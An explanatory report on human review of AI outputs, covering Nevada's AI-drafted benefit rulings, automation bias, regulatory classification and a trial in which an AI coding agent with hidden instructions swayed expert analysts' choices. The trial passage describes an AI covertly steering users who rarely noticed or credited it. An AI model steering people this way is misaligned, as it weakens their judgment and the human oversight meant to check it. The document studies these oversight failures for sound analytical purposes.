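# Human review of critical AI outputs: decisions, public claims and records

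## What reviewing an AI output involves

In human review of an AI output, a person examines a specific item that an AI system has produced, such as a letter, recommendation or report, and has the power to change or stop it before others rely on it. Organisations use it because AI systems now draft a lot of text that people act on, publish or file, and some of that text is wrong. Review matters most for critical outputs, meaning those whose intended or likely use could cause serious, hard-to-reverse or widely spread harm if they are wrong. A ruling that refuses someone unemployment benefit is an everyday example, and the state of Nevada has paid for a system to draft such rulings.

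### A benefits ruling in Nevada

A person in Nevada who disagrees with a decision about unemployment benefits can appeal. A state employee acting as a kind of referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. The pandemic left the state's employment agency with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive unemployment benefits*, and the agency asked Google for help. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the backlog has since subsided but the project continued, at a total cost of $2.6 million. Poor accuracy delayed the project, and the agency was still preparing to use the AI tool on 10 March 2026, when Arab Times published *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers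 skeptical*.

Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes Nevada's planned procedure, which starts with a hearing on Zoom. The AI system takes in the transcript, compares the case with relevant earlier ones and with state and federal law, and generates a recommended decision to approve, deny or modify the claim. Thousands of dollars can depend on that recommendation, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*. A referee then checks the findings and the sections of law. If the referee agrees with the decision, they sign it. If not, staff revise the document and the agency investigates what happened.

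The text is a draft until it is signed, when it becomes a ruling. An error caught before then takes the agency a few minutes to fix. The release point is the moment an output takes effect, and a sign-off is a named person's recorded approval at that moment. If the ruling goes against the claimant, the agency's staff withhold the money, the claimant has to find the rent some other way, and a judge may read the ruling if the claimant takes the matter further. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, gave that last possibility as one of two reasons for wanting the drafts to be accurate. None of these people watched the referee check the draft, and they rely on the ruling because it comes from the agency.

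The ruling is a decision because it settles what happens to someone. It is also a record, because it stays in the file and people who read it later will take its account of the facts as established. An AI output can be a public claim too. If the agency asked the same system to summarise a year of appeals and put the summary in a press release, newspapers and legislators would repeat the figures without seeing any of the cases. A claimant who loses money has a strong reason to check the ruling closely for mistakes. Readers of a press release seldom have the means to check it, and a record may go unread for years.

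### Review and oversight

The referee's check is one part of human oversight, though discussions of AI policy often conflate the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition, developed at a research seminar the year before, of oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because it must be deliberate, lucky catches don't count. A clerk who happens to spot a bad ruling on the way to the printer does some good, but nobody assigned or trained the clerk to do this, so nobody can count on it happening again.

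Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm; their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people examine how the system behaves over many cases, then retrain it, redesign it or change how it is used. In compliance oversight, people enforce regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer responds to patients' reports by ordering developers to retrain a model.

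Human review, as used here, belongs to the real-time layer of oversight. In Nevada, a referee who corrects a wrong citation in one ruling is doing human review. Before launch, the agency also tested the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. Sewell said both faults had been fixed. This testing and repair is systemic oversight. Google's contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, and enforcing that requirement would be compliance oversight.

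Review at one layer can't replace review at another. Unfair treatment of a particular group may show only across hundreds of rulings that each look defensible alone, so a referee who reviews them one at a time might never notice it. A tool can also satisfy the contract and still get one appeal in ten wrong. The claimants in those appeals need someone to stop the wrong ruling, even if the tool's average is good.

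Reviews differ in how much they aim to achieve. At the least demanding level in the framework, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, because people must identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The most ambitious aim is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy. The person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, and the pair is more accurate than either would be separately. Leaving good outputs alone is easy to undervalue. A referee who changes a correct ruling has raised a false alarm, and a claimant harmed by that change is no better off than one whose case the software got wrong.

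### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists who study automation have long had reasons to doubt that a competent reviewer who reads each draft will catch most of what is wrong with it. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system did not flag a problem (an error of omission).

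The faults that Nevada found in testing could lead to both kinds of error. If the draft cites the wrong law and the referee signs it, that is an error of commission. If the tool skips a document, such as a letter from the claimant's doctor, and the referee rules without considering it, that is an error of omission. The omission is harder for a reviewer to catch because nothing in the draft points to the letter. The referee can look up a wrong citation, but will find the missing letter only by going back to the file or remembering it from the hearing.

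Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the empirical studies of both, which researchers had mostly treated as separate, and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency arises when a person has several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so on this account it has little to do with laziness. A referee who has a full calendar of hearings and a queue of drafts, nearly all of them fine so far, will focus on what seems to need attention and check the drafts less carefully.

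Their review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. So Nevada's plan to involve two state workers in the process may not make the check twice as good. State senator Skip Daly, a critic of the project, said of the same worry, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

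This kind of comfort can also distort what an agency knows about its own tool. Under Nevada's 90 per cent standard, a decision counts as correct when state workers deem it correct. If those workers lean towards agreeing with the draft, the measured success rate rises even though the drafts are no better. There is a separate empirical literature on how often reviewers miss errors.

### Bainbridge's ironies

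A reviewer might recover lost attention on a better day, but lost skill is harder to regain. The classic argument about this loss of skill comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and gives examples from the flight deck. It argues that a designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the machinery and take over when it goes wrong.

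Both duties are harder than they look. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only monitored it may now be, in effect, a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works only by acting on it and seeing the results. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

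Managers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to confirm that it is working properly. When a computer weighs more factors than a human can, and faster, nobody can follow its work in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if managers brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear on what basis the operator can judge the results. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

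Not all of this applies to a referee with a draft ruling. Bainbridge's case rests partly on the finding that people cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, whereas a referee gets a document that requires an action. A ruling can also wait until tomorrow, unlike an aircraft emergency. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", so the referee has an advantage over the plant operator, at least until the queue grows long enough to create time pressure.

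The argument about skill applies almost unchanged to referees. They now learn the law by applying it when they write rulings. Those who sign drafted rulings instead will get less of that practice, and newcomers may never have had it. Improving the tool makes this worse in one respect, because referees will see fewer wrong drafts and have less experience of what one looks like. Bainbridge also discusses the old practice of making operators keep a log so that they stay alert, and observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A referee can likewise sign a ruling without noticing what it says.

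Baxter and colleagues (2012) revisited the argument in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable. Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma for present-day AI, where using the systems may erode the expertise people need to oversee them.

### What a review needs in order to change anything

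A review can change the outcome only if the reviewer can see the error, knows enough to recognise it, has time to look, and has the authority to stop the output. Someone reviewing a legal decision, for example, needs both access to the exhibits and knowledge of the law.

Whether a reviewer sees the error depends on what they receive. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and a cue that is in another system or arrives late will not help. For a draft ruling, most of the cues are in the transcript and the exhibits, so a referee who receives only the draft can check little beyond its grammar and logic. A referee who also held the hearing is far better placed, because the hearing gave them a feel for the case. Bainbridge noted that plant operators similarly came in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was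 doing.

A reviewer needs knowledge of the subject to recognise the error. An incorrect section of Nevada law looks much like a correct one to somebody who has never had to apply either. Reviewers who fall out of practice may lose this knowledge.

The Nevada plan looks weakest on the time it would save. Officials say that the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and the agency expects review to add 10 to 30 minutes. An appeal would then take 15 to 35 minutes, compared with anything from 10 minutes to several hours without AI. The simplest appeals would therefore take longer than before. The savings come from the complicated ones, and they depend on a referee checking in half an hour what might have taken a colleague all morning to work out. This is reasonable for some errors, since testing a finished argument is often quicker than constructing one. It is less reasonable for the skipped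 document, because the only sure way to find out what a draft has left out is to read the file, which is a large part of the work the tool was supposed to save. Okemwa's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who said that the agency will get the savings it wants only "if the review is very cursory". A cursory enough review is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without an examination that could have changed the result.

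Nevada's referees have formal authority, since no ruling goes out without a sign-off and a referee can withhold it. But Gaube and colleagues also ask whether an intervention is feasible, given the effort, cost and delay involved. Disagreeing with a draft takes more work than signing it, because the referee has to revise the document and set off an inquiry into what happened. The inquiry is a sensible way to inform the people who maintain the tool, but if it takes up the referee's own time, it also makes every objection slightly more burdensome.

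A reviewer who meets all four conditions may still approve a bad draft. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out requirements that partly overlap with these. The overseer needs sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, which covers authority, and suitable epistemic access to the situation, which covers seeing and recognising the error. The paper adds self-control and fitting intentions. A tired referee may lack the self-control, and a referee whom managers judge by the number of files closed has a motive to sign whether or not the ruling is right. Gaube and colleagues warn that such productivity targets reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Whether or not the law then treats the person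 who signed as answerable, the claimant has received a ruling that nobody was in a position to check.

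## Which outputs count as critical

A doctor asks an AI system to summarise the history of a patient the doctor has treated for twenty years. The summary leaves out a blood clot from eight years ago. The doctor keeps it as a private note of what to raise at the next appointment, and the omission does no harm because the doctor remembers the clot. One night the patient arrives at hospital short of breath. A physician who has never met the patient reads the same summary, sees no history of clots and diagnoses a chest infection. The unchanged summary is now critical because the patient's life may depend on it.

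Whether an output is critical depends on how it is used. A draft ruling in Nevada that cited the wrong law did no harm in testing, but the same error in a live appeal could leave a claimant unable to pay rent.

Whether an output is critical depends on how it will be used, and its content is a clue to that use. A wrong drug dose can be harmless in a novel, but a page with a real patient's name, a drug and a dose will probably be used to treat that patient. This is a reason to count likely uses as well as intended ones. An organisation therefore can't identify critical outputs from a list of document types or software products. Its staff have to ask who will act on the output and what happens if it is wrong.

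### Five criteria

The most obvious criterion is how much harm an error could cause. An email with the wrong room number sends six people to the wrong floor, but a discharge letter that tells an arthritis patient to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly can kill a patient who follows it.

A mistake also matters more if nobody can undo it. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage can lend the money a fortnight later, but by then the seller may have found another buyer. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, rules out treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, according to the text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

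Whether an output is critical also depends on how many people an error would reach. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the effect fell disproportionately on disadvantaged students, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). A system shared across a country can mark down far more students than one harsh teacher could.

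How critical an output is depends partly on how soon someone would notice an error in it, because an unnoticed error keeps doing harm. If a code change stops a website from loading, its engineers will know within minutes. But if the change makes a pension fund credit each member with slightly too little service, some members may find out only when they retire.

The remaining criterion is whether people will rely on the output without seeing where it came from. An analyst who gets a market estimate from a chatbot has some reason to doubt it. Once the analyst pastes the figure into a slide, the directors will assume the analyst worked it out, so they won't have that reason to check it.

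Some of these criteria matter more than others. Severe, permanent harm is enough by itself to make an output critical, even if it reaches only one person and everybody knows that software wrote it. Slow discovery or a hidden origin rarely makes a trivial output critical, but either can do so in a borderline case because it reduces the chance of catching an error after release. An organisation that wants figures can estimate an expected loss, but rough answers are usually enough to decide whether a person should look at the output at all.

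| Output and use | Harm if wrong | Can it be undone? | People reached | When would someone notice? | AI origin visible? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary, kept by those who attended | Low | Easily | A few | Within days | Yes | No |
| Loan score, sent to a bank | High | Partly | One per score, many per system | Perhaps never | Seldom to the applicant | Yes |
| Press statement on a food recall | High | Poorly, once people have eaten the food | Thousands | Perhaps after someone falls ill | Seldom | Yes |
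| Clinical note, filed in a patient's record | High | Poorly, once treatment starts | One patient | Perhaps years later | Seldom | Yes |
| Code change to a payroll system | Moderate | Mostly, with back pay | All staff | Next payday or much later | To engineers only | Yes |
| Literature review, used as a private reading list | Low | Easily | One | On opening the papers | Yes | No |

The two outputs marked "no" could become critical if they were used differently. The meeting summary would be critical if a manager used it as proof of what an employee said before a dismissal, and the literature review would be if a committee based a treatment guideline on it. The payroll change is the most borderline case in the table. An error would do moderate, mostly repairable harm, but the change counts as critical because many people would be paid wrongly before anyone noticed.

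### When a score is the decision

The loan score is also awkward because the credit agency that calculates it doesn't decide whether to lend. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency can therefore argue that the bank makes the decision.

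A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court papers as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, what lay behind the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights it gave to different factors as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The judges were also concerned that counting only the refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

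On this reasoning, the same score could be a decision when it goes to one lender and background information when it goes to another, and nobody could tell which from the score alone. The ruling is the clearest legal support for classifying outputs by use, but it also shows a drawback of doing so, because the agency's legal position depends on how its customers tend to use its scores.

### Lists, levels and a "principal basis"

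The AI Act instead classifies systems by their intended purpose. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, credit, policing and the courts. A system intended for a listed use is normally high-risk. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example very close to Nevada's tool. They classify a system as high-risk if it analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. Adding a person to the process doesn't lower the classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a person's real involvement can take a decision outside the article's scope.

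The Act does allow exceptions for systems on the list. A provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, can exempt one that

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves work that a person has already completed,
- compares completed human decisions with earlier patterns, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, or
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

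A system that profiles people can't use any of these exceptions. The provider makes the assessment itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the registration duty but reduced the information required.

To decide whether a task is preparatory, the European Commission looks at how close it is to the final human decision. Software that points a benefits officer to the relevant law can qualify, but software that recommends an outcome or evaluates the particular case cannot.

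Canada grades systems by impact instead of listing uses. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment. Before launching a system, officials complete a questionnaire to determine which of four impact levels it falls under. Effects at Level I are minor, reversible and brief, while those at Level IV are very serious and irreversible. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Of the regimes compared here, Canada's comes closest to the criteria of severity and reversibility, though it applies them to a system in advance and not to each output.

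United States federal agencies use the category "high-impact AI", which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, restates the test that the AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights. OMB requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

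Like the Court of Justice's "draws strongly", "principal basis" refers to the weight that people give to an output, which is hard to know before they start using it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending and left the final decision to officers. The EDPS reports that officers frequently followed the tool, and advises presuming that a system is deciding by itself wherever its operators rely on it heavily. This is sensible, but an agency filling in a form before launch can only predict how heavily its operators will rely on the system.

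None of these triggers would clearly apply to the press statement in the table. They mainly cover decisions about people, and the European Commission classes software that helps courts draft press releases among "ancillary administrative activities". That may be right for a law that imposes heavy duties on software companies, but the absence of a legal trigger doesn't mean that an organisation can leave an output unreviewed.

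### When the use changes

Providers have to classify a system under the AI Act before they put it on the market, but its outputs can later be used for other purposes. The European Commission leaves speech-to-text software for court hearings off the high-risk list because it considers the software's purpose to be only transcription. It accepts that a transcript may later form part of the evidence and that inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights. If a transcript drops the "not" from "I did not see him", for example, it reverses the witness's testimony.

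The Commission's position has some merit, because a law has to place duties on somebody at a definite moment, and a company that sells transcription software can't follow every transcript. The Commission accepts that the classification could change if another system then summarises the key arguments for a judge. But the transcript may already contain the error before the second system summarises it.

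General-purpose tools make the problem worse. A company might buy a chatbot to help with emails, and a manager might then start using it to rank job applicants. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool sets its intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's legal obligations. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the intended purpose also includes high-risk uses if the provider markets the tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. DLA Piper's reading fits best where the provider has clearly excluded hiring. If the provider sells the tool as good for everything, the draft guidelines put much more of the burden on the provider. Neither reading helps applicants if nobody at the company has noticed that the manager now uses the chatbot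 for hiring.

The American rules also have a gap. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, the federal definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. On its face, that could exclude a writing assistant that an official uses to summarise an applicant's file, even though the official may rely on that summary as much as on one from a specialist system.

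Canadian departments have to update their assessments when a system's functions or scope change, which helps if someone reports the change. An organisation can do better with its own outputs by asking staff how a text will be used when they release it, since they know then where it is going, and asking again whenever someone wants to use it for something else.

### When preparation settles the outcome

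The exception for preparatory tasks is based on the assumption that they leave the later judgment open, which is often true. For example, software that files visa documents into fixed folders barely limits the judgment of the officer who reads them. The European Commission would exempt this software only if it does not rank, hide or label documents as more or less useful.

Its treatment of summaries is harder to defend. A system that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits can be exempt because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. As with Nevada's drafts, this review uses up much of the time the software saves. If the handler skips it, a diagnosis missing from the summary can determine the outcome of the claim.

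The Commission's distinction between facts and evaluation has a similar problem. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt because it only supplies existing facts, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk. Yet where eligibility starts at 65, a wrong age can decide the claim just as a wrong legal answer can. The better argument for the distinction is that a wrong age is easier to notice, since a handler can check it in seconds, but this holds only if the handler does check.

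In hiring, an early step that looks clerical can settle the outcome. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores the applicants and ranks them into a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. If the software misses a nursing qualification when it extracts text from a CV, the applicant may rank so low that the recruiter never sees their name. The European Commission's answer is to assess linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision. Someone who reviews only the shortlist would still miss the error, because the applicant it harmed isn't on it.

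### Too many outputs to review

If summaries, transcripts and extracted facts can all be critical, reviewers may have more work than they can do. Suppose a hospital's staff generate 2,000 AI drafts a day and each review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* warns that mandatory review scales poorly, delays critical decisions and tires reviewers until their attention slips. A long queue of mostly sound drafts can also make reviewers complacent. Too broad a definition of "critical" could therefore lead reviewers to miss errors in the outputs that matter most.

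This is a good reason to keep the category small, and the Commission makes a similar argument for the AI Act, saying that a limited list spares most systems in the eight areas an unnecessary burden. It is a weaker reason for going back to lists of tools or document types, because classifying by use removes outputs from review as well as adding them. A rule that required review of everything the software wrote would include all 2,000 of the hospital's drafts, even though most may be rotas, reminders and private notes.

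In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. People would take an active part in high- and medium-risk decisions. For low-risk ones, they would monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. In one of their examples, software processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes difficult cases to a person, including those where the seriousness is in doubt. This saves a lot of reading, but if the software labels a serious reaction "non-serious" and doesn't flag it as doubtful, a reviewer may never see the report. That label is therefore a critical output, even when the reports are routine.

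## How a recommendation becomes a decision

A drug-safety reviewer can't correct a mislabelled report that never reaches the queue. Software can also determine the outcome of a case that does reach a reviewer, by selecting which parts of it the reviewer sees.

### From thirty bids to one signature

Suppose thirty firms bid to run a city's school buses, and software reads the bids and writes a two-page comparison of the best three. The software has to select evidence, and the comparison will omit the firms' accident records if they are in a state database rather than in the bids. It also has to turn "a good operator" into something measurable, such as the price per mile or the share of buses that arrive on time. If it doesn't measure staff turnover, a firm whose drivers stay for twenty years gets no credit for that. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026)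 argues that authority often begins at this stage, before anyone makes a final decision. Turning merit into a score or need into a predicted cost helps determine which options look realistic.

The software then ranks the three firms. The top one may lead by a single point out of a hundred, but the page shows only that it ranks first. When the city's procurement director opens the approval form, that firm's name is already filled in as the default, the option that takes effect if nobody changes it. The director can accept it with one click, but has to write a memo to choose another firm.

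The director also has only forty minutes before the council's papers close. AI can make a shortage of time worse, because it produces text faster than people can read it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company that makes the Claude models. Its staff make heavy use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few employers use AI as much as Anthropic does, so these figures aren't typical, but they show how serious the shortage can become.

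Once the director has clicked to approve, a lawyer draws up the contract and a finance officer releases the money. Two years later an auditor opens the file and reads that the director selected the firm after a review. None of these people sees the one-point gap or the 27 bids that the comparison left out. They reasonably take the signature to mean that someone weighed the alternatives. When the contract comes up for renewal, the original approval may count in the firm's favour.

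Tony Bader, a company executive, describes the same pattern in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). He argues that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. He adds that oversight becomes "ceremonial" if managers have to defend every departure from a recommendation. The article is an opinion piece and offers no data on how often this happens. Economists have described the pattern more exactly, in work on human subordinates.

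### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows nothing about a set of projects can veto any of them, but will usually approve the one that a well-informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority, although the manager still has formal authority.

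Their model shows why a sensible manager lets this happen. The manager's favourite project is worth *B* to the manager, who can investigate and will identify it with probability *E*. The subordinate becomes informed with probability *e*. If only the subordinate is informed, the manager approves the subordinate's favourite, which is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to the manager on average. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because a project picked blindly could be a disaster. Before the cost of investigating, the manager can therefore expect

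*E B* + (1 − *E*) *e α B*.

Raising *E* is worth *B*(1 − *αe*) per unit. If the subordinate knows nothing, *e* is zero and investigating is worth the full *B*. If *e* and *α* are both 0.95, investigating is worth less than a tenth of *B*. The manager will then investigate very little, and the subordinate will decide with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, which is close to 0.95.

In the bus example, the director is the manager and the software is the subordinate. In this model, even a perfectly attentive director would check the software less as it improved, whereas psychologists attribute weak checking to limited attention. The director's formal authority would stay the same. The EU Court of Justice was in effect testing for real authority when it asked whether lenders drew strongly on SCHUFA's credit score.

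Software differs from a subordinate in ways that mostly weaken the case for deferring to it. In the model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled less often puts more effort into finding good projects, so the manager gains something by overruling less. Software doesn't work harder when people overrule it less. The manager in the model also knows *α*, roughly how far the subordinate's preferences match the manager's own. A director with a new tool has to find this out by checking, and may never do so if the early recommendations look good. The manager also investigates independently, whereas a director who studies the two-page comparison relies on evidence the software selected.

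### A trial decided by coin flips

Real authority is hard to measure in an ordinary office. When a director approves the top-ranked firm, nobody can tell whether the director would have picked it anyway. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) solved this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by choosing an AI agent's recommendations at random.

Researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The client was an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Its board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and had set a threshold of a 3 to 4 per cent gain in productivity, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

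The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over time.
- They could estimate the effect for the whole membership or only for the farms that had enrolled.
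- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case, but the choice can affect the answer. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5 per cent but leads farms to spend more on fertiliser, so yield per unit of cost rises by only 2 per cent. The service then meets the board's threshold on yield per hectare but not on yield per unit of cost.

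For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. It had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about these instructions, and none of them guessed.

Analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This means an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Neither analysts with more experience nor those who trusted AI less were reliably less affected.

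Some analysts deferred to the agent without having formed a view of their own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the analyst had not yet taken a position when the agent stated its own in 77 per cent of the decisions. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Prior opinions gave limited protection, as analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed.

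Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. They may just have been answering the question, since someone who finds an argument convincing has little reason to say where it came from. Professionals can also give inaccurate accounts of what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of homes. Estate agents' valuations followed the listing price as closely as students' did, but the students admitted its influence and the estate agents largely denied it.

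A later reader of the analysis sees the same thing whether the analyst was persuaded or just went along. The file contains a choice, a good reason for it and an expert's name, but it doesn't show that a coin flip would have produced the opposite choice with an equally good reason.

### How far the trial goes

The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the p-value was 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The trial therefore did not establish that the agent's push at the last step changed the outcome. With only 50 people, it did not rule out a substantial effect either.

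The earlier choices may have mattered more. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations knowing only which options the agent favoured on the four analytical choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it carries less weight than the main result, but it is consistent with how the board's threshold works. Once an analyst has settled how to measure productivity and which farms to count, the resulting estimate may leave little to decide. A review that starts with the recommendation could therefore miss most of the agent's influence.

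The setting was also artificial. The study used one task with synthetic data, and no real farms were at stake. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and an agent without such instructions might present both options more evenly. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic and the other was in its fellowship programme, though a company has little obvious interest in finding that its product sways experts without their noticing.

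The instruction to take sides is the most serious of these limits, because it leaves open whether an ordinary agent would have any preference to pass on. The researchers therefore ran the agent without that instruction, and it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of those runs, according to KIberblick. An ordinary agent may argue less forcefully for its choices, but it usually makes the same ones rather than choosing at random for each user.

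### When several experts agree

In the trial, analysts got different advice depending on coin flips. In ordinary use, many analysts would get the same advice, and their reports would tend to agree. A minister who receives three reports with the same conclusion will probably be more confident in it than after reading one. Whether that confidence is justified depends on why the reports agree.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each analyst working alone picks the right one 70 per cent of the time. If three analysts work independently and agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 per cent. If all three instead adopt the answer of one model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the minister still receives three matching reports, but the probability that they are right is only 70 per cent.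 Real cases fall in between, since analysts add some judgement of their own, but nobody can tell from the reports how much.

Where there is no single right answer, agreement also misleads by making a debatable choice look like standard practice. If every analyst measures yield per hectare, the board may never learn that yield per unit of cost was an option. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of false consensus among teams that use the same model, and said it could even weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

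Users with opposing opinions may still get similar answers from AI agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave coding agents a question that many teams of social scientists had already analysed, whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Among the human teams, researchers' beliefs about immigration had been a major source of differences in their estimates. When the prompt stated an anti-immigration belief, each of the two agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. This is reassuring for anyone worried about researchers biasing the agent's results towards their politics. But it also means that a supporter and an opponent of immigration could each ask an agent, get nearly the same estimate, and take the other's agreement as confirmation. Other questions or prompts might change the agents' estimates more.

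### Michigan and Cigna

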